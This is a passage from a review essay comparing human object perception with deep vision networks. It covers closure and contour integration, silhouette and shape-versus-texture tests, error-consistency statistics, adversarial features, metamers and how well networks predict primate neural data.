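The rival explanation goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. On his view, people see whatever would most probably have produced the image. In modern terms, an observer picks the scene with the highest value of

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene).

This also predicts a complete disc. A square in front of a complete disc produces this kind of picture wherever the two overlap, but a notched disc produces it only if the notch lines up exactly with the square. If one placement in 1,000 would do that, the notched disc is 1,000 times less likely to have produced the picture, even if notched discs are as common as complete ones.

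The two principles can be translated into each other. An efficient code describes a scene of probability p in −log2(p) bits, so a scene that is 1,000 times less likely takes about 10 more bits. The most likely scene is then the one with the shortest total description, which is the bits for the scene plus the bits for the image given the scene. In this sense, *The Limiting Case of Amodal Completion* can hold that the simplest description is also the most likely. However, the equivalence holds only if the code reflects how often scenes occur. A code based on symmetry and repetition may give a long description to an irregular shape that is very common, such as a pebble.

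A grey disc shaded so that it is lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is lighter at the bottom looks like a dent. A bump and a dent are equally simple, so the simplicity principle alone cannot explain the difference, but the likelihood principle can, because light usually comes from above.

This dispute matters for networks because training on photographs exposes them to the regularities of real scenes. A network that groups image elements as people do may have learned which elements usually belong to the same object, without any preference for short descriptions.

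### Closure and grouping in trained networks

In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Been Kim, Emily Reif and colleagues (2021) tested closure by comparing a network's internal response to a complete figure, such as a triangle, with its responses to fragments of that figure. The responses were more alike when the fragments lined up, so that a person would see a triangle with gaps, than when they were disordered. Because the network had been trained only to classify natural images, the researchers suggested that adaptation to the statistics of natural scenes might be enough to produce closure. The result shows that the network responds similarly to aligned fragments and a whole triangle, but not that it represents the missing edges.

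Biscione and Bowers (2023) got less favourable results from a broader set of tests in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, which covered 16 convolutional and attention-based networks. With patterns of dots, convolutional networks responded to proximity, orientation and alignment much as people do, but only at the output layer. With more complex shapes, most networks showed grouping effects for only a few sets of images. No network showed them in its early or middle layers. Psychologists usually think grouping happens before recognition and makes it easier. In a network that groups elements only at its output, the order may be reversed, with two patterns treated as similar because they lead to similar category scores.

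Doshi and colleagues tested whether weak grouping comes from the architecture or from the training. They studied contour integration, the linking of separate edge fragments into one contour. Each image contained 256 small striped patches in a slightly irregular grid. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path, while the rest pointed in random directions. Each of these images had a partner with the same patches in the same positions, except that the 12 contour patches also pointed in random directions. A network therefore couldn't detect the contour from the density of the patches and had to compare the directions of neighbouring patches.

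The researchers used AlexNet, an old convolutional network with no feedback or attention. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity to detect whether an image contained a contour, a task where chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy never exceeded 60% for an untrained AlexNet and peaked at 68% for one trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network on contour detection raised the peak to 94.3%.

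They also checked that the retrained network was not relying on a shortcut. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer highlighted the patches along the contour, and the network was more sensitive to those patches when they were aligned than when they had the same positions but were not aligned. Detection was also poor in the second convolutional layer (59.6%) and good in the last pooling layer (91.5%). Units in later layers respond to larger areas of the image, and the researchers found that a gradual increase in this area from layer to layer was important for linking the patches.

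Retrained networks also matched a more complex human effect called uncrowding. People find it harder to judge a shape when other shapes surround it, but adding still more shapes can make the judgement easier again, apparently because people see the surrounding shapes as a separate group. Earlier researchers had argued that networks without feedback could not reproduce this effect. Doshi and colleagues found that such networks did not show it after ordinary training but could after further training.

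These results count against the strongest claims about architecture. Kayyam (2026) argues in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias is rooted in the design of convolutional networks without feedback, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. He calls for new architectures that can integrate information across the image. AlexNet's success shows that a convolutional network can do at least one kind of integration when trained on a task that requires it. Kayyam could reply that ordinary classification does not produce this ability, and the 68% result supports him. Doshi and colleagues do not suggest that people acquire it through special training. The networks that best matched human performance were trained on gentle curves, in which the direction changes by about 20 degrees from one patch to the next, so a network also needed the right examples to become sensitive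 to the same contours as people.

### Recognising objects from fragments

*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary conference abstract, describes a test that is closer to everyday object recognition than detecting a line among random patches. Fifty people and 1,038 networks had to identify objects from 12 familiar categories, such as bananas and shovels. The people first saw highly fragmented black-and-white versions of the objects.

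A year earlier, several of the same researchers had published a full account of such an experiment in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025). People were accurate even when little of the contour was visible. Most of the more than 1,000 networks barely exceeded chance, and only those trained on billions of images began to approach human performance. People also did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the contour than when they were marks with no direction. Networks that shared this advantage tended to recognise more objects, and the advantage grew with the size of the training set.

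The size of the training set seems to matter a great deal here, but the reason is unclear. Collections of billions of web images probably contain many sketches, logos and diagrams, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A network trained on the larger collection may be better at linking fragments in general, or it may just have been trained on more line drawings. The researchers also found that training a network to integrate contours increased its shape bias on cue-conflict images, which suggests that this ability affects more than the recognition of fragmented drawings.

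### Silhouettes and rearranged parts

A silhouette keeps an object's outline but removes its colour, texture and internal detail. Baker, Lu and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes, outlines and pictures of glass figurines in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). The models tested were AlexNet and VGG-19, according to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). The networks could not classify the outlines or the figurines but recognised some of the black silhouettes. When the researchers filled silhouettes with another object's texture, shape had some influence on the answers for manufactured objects but little or none for animals.

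The networks recognised some silhouettes, so Baker and colleagues tested which shape information the networks used. They first rearranged silhouettes to keep local features but destroy the overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The researchers then kept the overall shape but added tiny serrations along the edge. People had no difficulty with these silhouettes, but the networks could no longer classify them.

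The rearranged silhouettes are better evidence than the serrated ones that the networks relied on local features. A serrated edge changes the contour's direction at almost every point and looks unlike anything in a photo collection, so it might disrupt even a network that also used overall shape. Neither test supports the paper's stronger conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape. A network that represents how local features fit together can still give the same answer after a rearrangement if the features alone are sufficient.

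In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) tried to teach networks to use overall shape. They retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell circles from squares, then tested them on squares made of small curves and circles made of small corners. The networks classified these images by the small elements, as one would expect from a shortcut, since both the elements and the overall shape had predicted the label in training. The researchers then varied the elements during training so that they no longer predicted the label. The networks gave many more answers that matched the overall shape, but further tests found no sensitivity to how the elements were arranged. A network can therefore give more answers that match the overall shape by some other means.

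*Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (Baker and Elder, 2022) tested whether newer designs did any better. "Configural" refers to the arrangement of an object's parts. The tests used three versions of animal silhouettes, which are described in *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for networks. One version was intact, and another was split into two adjacent pieces. The third, called "Frankenstein", remained a single connected shape and kept most of its local features, but its overall arrangement was wrong.

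People were much less accurate with both altered versions. The networks did about equally well with the intact and the Frankenstein silhouettes. Baker and Elder also tried changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more like the brain, but the networks still weren't sensitive to the arrangement.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the network is for. A rearranged bear still has a bear's ears and paws, so "bear" is a reasonable label, and a classifier unaffected by the change is arguably more robust than a person. The result is a problem when the arrangement carries information, for example when two objects share the same parts, or when someone uses the network as a model of human vision.

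BagNets classified photographs well even though they ignored the arrangement of an image's parts. The 2023 review adds that a BagNet behaved much like several ordinary networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, in its sensitivity to image features and in how it combined different parts of an image. Networks of that generation can therefore be described fairly well as using a collection of local features.

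### Images made from the same pieces

That description fits some later networks less well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged differently to show objects from two different categories. An observer that responded only to the patches would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could get at most one right. The score is how often a network recognises both.

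Scores varied widely across the 86 networks tested. Transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did best. A BagNet stayed at chance, so networks could not solve the task by looking at the seams between patches. When the researchers prevented attention in the high-scoring networks from combining information over long distances, their performance collapsed. This is good evidence that these networks used the arrangement, because it comes from changing how they worked as well as from observing their answers.

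Unlike the cue-conflict score, the anagram test measures whether a network can use the arrangement of parts, and it does not penalise the network for also using texture. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary conference abstract from some of the same researchers, examines how such networks combine the parts.

The best networks in this test differed from the older ones in architecture, training method and amount of data, so their success cannot be credited to attention alone. Still, the comparison shows that not all image networks are insensitive to arrangement.

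### Outlines filled with crosses

A study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues found a persistent weakness in a much larger group of networks. According to the dpa-AFX article *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the New York University researchers compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind was filled with many small objects, which preserved the objects' internal details but removed the usual outline.

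No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Networks trained on images together with text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged alone. Deutschlandfunk (2026), which reported the study on 20 September, quotes He's view that current image-recognition models are by no means as human-like as many people assume. Neither news report gives accuracies, so the gap between networks and people could be small for the best networks and large for the rest.

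In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles, chain mail or nematodes.

These answers make some sense, because they are ImageNet categories and a field of small crosses does look something like chain mail or a crossword. The cross-filled outlines therefore combine a shape with a conflicting pattern, as the cue-conflict images do, and a network that recognised the cat might still have given "chain mail" a higher score. The black silhouettes are a better test of what networks can recognise, because they contain no competing pattern.

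The silhouette and anagram tests require different abilities, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Networks trained with text were among the best on the anagram test, where the pieces keep their internal markings and textures and the network has to combine them. A silhouette has no internal markings, so the network must recognise the object from its boundary. A network could be good at relating eyes, ears and fur across an image and still make little use of a bare outline.

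### Shading and three-dimensional shape

Silhouettes also remove shading, a cue to the shape of most real objects that arises because light falls unevenly on curved surfaces and one part of an object can cast a shadow on another. Earlier tests handled shading badly. Some filled a flat silhouette with a new texture, which removed all the shading. Others combined a new texture with a greyscale photograph of the object, which kept some of the original texture, such as the markings around a cat's eyes.

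Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided both problems by using computer models of objects with plain white surfaces. They rendered 100 models from ten categories, each from 12 angles, and combined every view with 100 textures. One set of 120,000 images kept the shading and shadows, and a matching set kept only the outline. The networks were a vision transformer, a Swin transformer and three ResNet-50s, two of them trained in ways meant to increase their use of shape.

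People identified 87% of the shapes from outlines alone, while the networks identified 35%. Adding shading and shadows narrowed the gap, though people still did better than every network. It also reduced the networks' texture bias, so some of the bias in earlier tests probably came from removing information about shape.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though. In one part of the experiment, the 125 participants were told to name the shape and ignore the texture. The networks could not receive such an instruction and gave a single answer to an image whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. The 87% measures how well people can name the shape when they try, while the 35% also depends on which cue the networks favour. A fairer test would train a simple classifier on each network's internal activity to report the shape.

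The effect of viewpoint is more informative, because it depends on comparisons within each kind of observer. Shading helped people most when they saw an object from an unusual angle, such as from behind, but it helped networks most with familiar angles. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out the object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The results fit that account, but the unusual views may also have been so difficult for networks that shading could not help them much. In that case, the pattern would reflect the difficulty of the images more than the use of shading.

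Networks do better when the input gives them the three-dimensional shape directly. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, used point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface. People watched the cloud rotate on a screen and chose from ten categories, while the networks received the points' coordinates. With 20% of the original 1,024 points, people were right 86.4% of the time and the network Point Transformer 87.1%. DGCNN, a convolution-based network, fell to 48.6%.

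Part of this robustness may come from training, during which the researchers randomly removed up to 87.5% of the points from each cloud. The sparsest test displays were therefore within the range covered in training. This cannot explain the difference between the two networks, however, because both were trained the same way. Point Transformer is about five times as large, which might have helped, but further tests pointed mainly to the way it reduces the number of points in stages, summarising each neighbourhood at the same time. When the researchers removed such stages, the network lost much of its similarity to people.

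In another experiment, people coped well with changes in local geometry but did much worse when an object's parts were scrambled. Transformer-based networks followed this pattern more closely than convolution-based ones, so a network can learn to depend on the overall arrangement of a three-dimensional object. The result does not apply directly to image classifiers, which must first recover depth from a flat picture.

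### Missing information, unused information and preference

A network that fails to recognise a silhouette may have no usable representation of the overall shape, or it may represent the shape in its middle layers but not use it for the final answer.

The contour experiment shows how to tell these cases apart. The 68% peak for the ImageNet-trained AlexNet came from a simple classifier reading the activity of an otherwise unchanged network, so the network contained only a little easily extracted information about contours. The 94.3% peak came after training had changed the network itself, so it shows what the architecture can learn, but not that the information was there beforehand. Researchers could apply the first method to the silhouettes that Kato and He used. If a simple classifier could identify the objects from a network's internal activity, the network's errors would come from its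 final layer. Researchers would also have to include rearranged silhouettes, because the classifier might succeed by using local pieces of the outline.

Whether a network recognises a silhouette of a cat does not show whether it prefers simple scenes. The task does not require the network to choose between a simple scene and a complicated one that fits the image equally well, so a network with no such preference could still recognise every silhouette.

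The square and the disc would make a better test. Researchers could train one network on scenes in which the shape behind the square is always a complete disc, and another on scenes in which it is usually a disc with a notch that fits the square. The task would have to require each network to represent the hidden part, for example by predicting what appears when the square moves away. The researchers would then show both networks the ambiguous picture. If the second network predicted a notch, it would have learned the likelier scene, but if it still predicted a complete disc despite enough examples to learn otherwise, that would be evidence of a preference for the simpler scene.

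## Comparisons of human and machine errors

To find out whether people and networks recognise objects in the same way, researchers compare both their accuracy and which images they get wrong. Two observers who each name 90% of a set of photographs correctly may fail on entirely different ones. One may struggle with animals seen from behind and the other with animals on unusual backgrounds.

### Error consistency

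Two accurate observers agree on most images whatever their methods, because most of their answers are right. Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this chance level. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, based it on Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to compare raters. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong should be

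chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images. A negative κ means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

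Suppose two observers are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 90%, Cohen's κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Both are wrong on 50 of the images, compared with 10 expected by chance. Raw agreement is a poor guide to shared errors because the observers would still agree on 80% of the images if they shared none.

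Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of outcomes that one in effect copies from the other. For example, κ would be 0.44 if the second observer copied the first one's success or failure on 44% of the images and responded independently on the rest.

The κ measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a car, that counts as a shared error. Observers may also share errors because some images are blurred or badly cropped, so a high κ doesn't prove that they use the same method.

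### Which errors people and networks share

The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues reused the images and human answers from the cue-conflict experiment, along with silhouettes and line drawings. On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a ResNet-50 and a person, and 0.080 between the older AlexNet and a person.

The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections designed to resemble the primate visual system. It had a leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks mainly by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50, so the feedback connections had hardly changed which images it got wrong.

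Among the 16 standard convolutional networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate networks made less human-like errors, but there were only two human participants for these images.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 90 people. It used 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. The table gives averages over these sets.

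| Network | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M, a ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL, a ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

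Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained partly on labels generated by another network, was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were less human-like than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people, and researchers found that its training method and transformer architecture mattered in combination. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method of learning from text did poorly, so the method alone was not enough. Better labels were probably not the reason for CLIP's result, because a ResNet-50 trained on labels from CLIP did not improve much on any measure.

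In 2023, Jaini and colleagues claimed that the errors of image generators used as classifiers agreed more closely with human errors than those of earlier models had. All of these models predate the vision-language models now in use, whose agreement with human errors could be quite different.

### Why networks make the same errors as one another

The 2021 study proposes that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. If so, changing the data should alter a network's errors more than changing its architecture does. A vision transformer's errors should also resemble a ResNet-50's more than BagNet-9's do, because BagNet-9 is restricted to tiny image patches and cannot learn every shortcut.

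| κ with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Restyled photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The results mostly fit both predictions. The exceptions are silhouettes for the first, where the training data made little difference, and cue-conflict images for the second, where BagNet-9 came close to the transformer. Shared shortcuts are a reasonable explanation, and would be consistent with the planted-cue experiments in which very different architectures relied on the same cue. But networks trained on the same photographs might equally share core features and do poorly on the same images. The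 experiment changed the training data as a whole, so it doesn't identify which features were responsible or show that they were simple.

### How accuracy limits the score

Although the formula corrects for chance agreement, κ still depends on accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 90% of images and a network on 60%. Even if the network fails on every image that the person fails on, the two agree on only 70% of the images. Chance agreement is 58%, so κ can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.29. If one observer is perfect and the other is not, κ is always 0.

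On cue-conflict images, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the shape. If people gave the shape answer to 80% of the images and a network to 20%, the highest possible κ would be about 0.12. In that case, a κ of 0.068 would be further from "no shared errors" than it looks. The low value largely reflects older networks' choice of texture when the cues conflicted. If texture is the more available cue in these images, a preference for available cues would explain much of the mismatch.

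The same limit makes it harder to interpret the relationship between accuracy and human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly in the five of the 17 sets where people did better than the networks (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs). Some of the increase in κ may come from the limit rising as the accuracies converge. In the other 12 sets, where networks had overtaken people, κ did not improve with accuracy.

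Noisy Student's κ of 0.169 is far below the limit set by differences in accuracy. If people were right on 70% of images and a network on 83%, κ could still reach 0.65. These figures are averages over many conditions, some with tighter limits, but a gap that large probably reflects different errors as well.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which people are right half the time. κ then equals the share of outcomes that a network in effect copies from people, whatever the network's accuracy. They also calculated that with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed the published data, the general gap remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant. The order of the networks in the first table is therefore less reliable than the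 finding that people resemble one another more than networks resemble people.

### Features that people do not use

Error consistency shows that people and networks differ, but not why. One possible cause is that networks use information that people overlook. Adversarial perturbations may be an example, since they can fool a network but are usually too small for a person to notice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial changes to an image work because they alter features that predict the label. They picked a random class for each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset, made tiny changes until a trained network assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs called ships and frogs called trucks. Yet a new network trained only on these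 pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In a stricter version, the researchers labeled every picture of one class as the next class. A network that learned the visible objects would then misclassify almost every test photograph, but the new network classified about 44% correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help identify the objects in them.

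A network could use these patterns because they are predictive, even without a bias toward simple rules. The experiment did not measure how easy the patterns were to learn compared with outlines or parts. The universal perturbations in Shah and colleagues' planted-cue data are a clearer case of a network using a simple rule, because the researchers knew which cue was simpler. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias tended to be less resistant to adversarial changes. This suggests that the bias can contribute to this vulnerability, but it doesn't establish that the patterns themselves are simple.

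Adversarial training can be used to test how much these features matter for human-like errors. It trains a network on images altered to fool it, so that fragile patterns stop being useful. The 2021 study included five ResNet-50s that differed in the strength of this training. Error consistency with people (κ) rose from 0.178 in the most weakly trained network to 0.240 in the most strongly trained, and shape bias also rose, while accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. The networks shared an architecture and a set of photographs, so the effect of the training is easier to isolate than in most comparisons, though the difference in κ is small.

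The training made the networks more like people in only some respects. The more strongly Geirhos and colleagues' networks had been trained this way, the more accuracy they lost on randomly damaged images, and rotating images by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

### Differences that networks ignore

Networks can also treat images as equivalent when people see them as completely different. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using networks that can run in reverse because their final activity determines the input exactly. That activity includes the class scores and many other values that play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the other values from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave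 it exactly the same scores as the first.

Some invariance of this kind is unavoidable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an ImageNet classifier reduces them to 1,000 scores, so large numbers of images must share the same scores. This becomes a problem when images with the same scores show objects that people would put in different categories.

In these reversible networks, the final activity still contained the information about the second image, but the classifier did not use it. The researchers attribute this failure to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough information to separate the training labels but not for using everything the label depends on. A simple rule could easily produce the same failure. A network that identifies zebras by stripes alone will give similar scores to a zebra and to striped clothing, and gradient starvation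 explains why it might never learn a zebra's other features.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for ordinary neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. To make one, they started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image did. The network gave both images the same label. People then tried to assign the synthetic image to one of 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

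People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. For many networks, metamers made from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guess. Networks trained without labels produced the same result, so label-based training cannot be the only cause. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still less recognisable than natural images.

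One network's metamers were often unrecognisable to other networks too. This is evidence against a shared simple rule as the whole explanation, because if every network relied on the same easy cue, the metamer should preserve it and other networks should respond to it. Much of the mismatch seems to come from peculiarities of individual networks. This is compatible with the high error consistency between networks, because the two tests use very different images. Sketches and silhouettes still resemble things in the world, whereas the method for making metamers can produce images unlike anything in a network's training data.

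### Accuracy and likeness to primate vision

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a primate brain region involved in object recognition. Neuroscientists therefore had reason to hope that engineering progress would produce better models of vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) presents three datasets and argues that the relationship has now reversed.

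| Data | What researchers compared with the network | Network where the trend turned |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score recordings from monkeys | Responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex | VOneGRCNN, a recurrent network |
| Recordings while monkeys looked at different parts of an image | Maps of neural activity across the image | TResNet |
| ClickMe, an online game | The parts of a photograph that people marked as useful for recognition | An adversarially trained ResNet-50 |

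In the first dataset, networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variation. Beyond that accuracy, their predictions got worse. For the second dataset, the researchers tested hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 had reached human accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four had exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

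In the third dataset, the best network captured about half of the variation in people's maps. More accurate networks matched the maps less well and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks on the human maps improved the match, so the decline isn't inevitable in deep networks.

The decline appears in three datasets, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark. Its size is less certain, because the trend lines follow the best-scoring network at each level of accuracy, not the average one. If the turning point falls near the highest score, networks beyond it are bound to score lower. For the third dataset, the researchers estimated which pixels a network used from the gradient of its answer, and earlier work had found that adversarial training makes such gradients more meaningful. An adversarially trained network may therefore have ranked first on that dataset partly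 because its gradient maps were easier to read.

Linsley and colleagues also write that networks' patterns of error have grown more like people's, citing the two error-consistency studies, which support this only in part. The 2020 study found no such trend for two of its four kinds of image and the opposite trend for a third. In the 2021 study, the trend was limited to five of the 17 sets.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) had argued more optimistically that networks are increasingly aligning with brains, perhaps because both face similar tasks and data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence for alignment comes from the years when accuracy and neural prediction rose together, while the reversal concerns the most accurate networks.

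*Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* offers another explanation for the decline, based on 20 networks and 82,160 trials of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. It concludes that EEG signals mainly reflect how the brain divides a scene into parts, before it identifies objects. A network could then become better at naming objects without predicting the signals any better. This explanation is plausible for EEG, but it doesn't directly explain the monkey data, which came from neurons in a region that processes objects.

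### What a prediction score can establish

Researchers usually predict a neuron's responses by fitting a weighted sum of the activity in one network layer to part of the recordings, then testing the fit on the rest. This procedure is flexible enough that it can succeed even if the network and the brain work differently. In ordinary photographs, fur and the outline of an animal occur together, so a network that detects only fur could predict the responses of a neuron that responds only to outlines. Researchers therefore need images that separate the two, just as they do when testing classifiers for shortcuts.

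*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that, after training and fitting, all the architectures it tested predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well. The paper suggests that the features they share, such as a series of layers with local filters, matter more than their differences. CORnet-S had already shown that a network can have a leading Brain-Score without making human-like errors.

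*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes deep networks' success at predicting brain activity to texture-like representations that networks and brains share. Researchers have widely taken this success instead as evidence that the two recognise objects by similar computations. The paper also starts from the observation that greater accuracy does not reliably improve neural prediction.

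In an earlier conference paper, *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) compared five architectures with EEG recordings from 57 people viewing images. They also made synthetic versions of the images that kept the textures but not the arrangement of the objects. A network's responses to these versions predicted people's EEG responses to images as well as its responses to the originals did. Any information about overall form in the networks' responses therefore added little to the prediction.

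*Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner) examined regions of the human brain that respond selectively to categories of object. Activity there could distinguish one category from another, but not a natural image from a scrambled version with similar features. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks were similarly insensitive to the arrangement of features. People easily tell the natural images from the scrambled ones, so they do not see objects as textures and must use information that these measurements miss. A network could match the recordings closely and still fail to recognize silhouettes that people find easy, or to detect rearranged figures that people find obviously wrong.

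Networks and people can appear similar even when they emphasise different properties of objects. According to *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), networks organise objects mainly by visual properties, while people give more weight to what the objects mean.

### Unequal tests

Studies rarely test people and networks under the same conditions. In the 2021 study, as in the cue-conflict experiment, people saw each image only briefly before a mask appeared. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so the finding that some networks outperform people applies to brief viewing.

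The researchers again mapped the networks' answers to the 16 categories that people chose from, which made the response options closer to equal. People and networks also received the same images at the same resolution.

People and networks were matched least closely in experience. People had a lifetime of seeing objects and 320 practice trials with undistorted images, while the networks were trained on between about a million and 940 million still images. CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast photographs, so some of the tests may not have been out-of-distribution for it.

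The choice of images alone can create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows this with an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs a little at a time until most people could no longer name the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next one, accuracy fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines, and they concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the images at the point where people's performance collapsed, so a large drop for people was almost guaranteed. When other researchers chose images at the point where a network failed, the network's accuracy fell more than people's. The 2020 paper used a more equal procedure and found that the original difference did not hold.

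The error-consistency studies control the images, response options and viewing time reasonably well, but not experience. Comparisons between networks can control all four, which is why the series of adversarially trained ResNet-50s is easier to interpret than the comparison between CLIP and AlexNet. The ClickMe comparison controls less, because people deliberately marked useful regions without being limited to a brief glimpse, while the networks' maps were computed. Malhotra and colleagues came closest to equal experience by teaching people and networks the same invented categories, but the networks still had far more training.

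## Experiments that try to change the bias

If simplicity bias makes networks rely on shortcuts, weakening the bias should reduce that reliance. The cleanest test would change the bias without changing the images or labels. Many methods for preventing shortcuts instead make the shortcut a worse predictor of the label. When such a method works, it confirms what the pneumonia experiment had already shown, that the correlation between shortcut and label matters, without showing whether simplicity does.

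### Learned activation functions

Changing the activation function is one way to alter the bias while keeping the data the same. Work on networks with random weights had linked ReLU units to a strong preference for simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for alternatives to ReLU.

They described an activation function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. In the search's inner loop, a network with random starting weights trained while the activation function stayed fixed. In the outer loop, the algorithm measured that network's loss on separate validation images and adjusted the heights to reduce it. It then started again with new random weights and a new sample of images, so that the result did not depend on a single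 set of starting weights or images. After the search, the researchers trained new networks from scratch with the resulting function.

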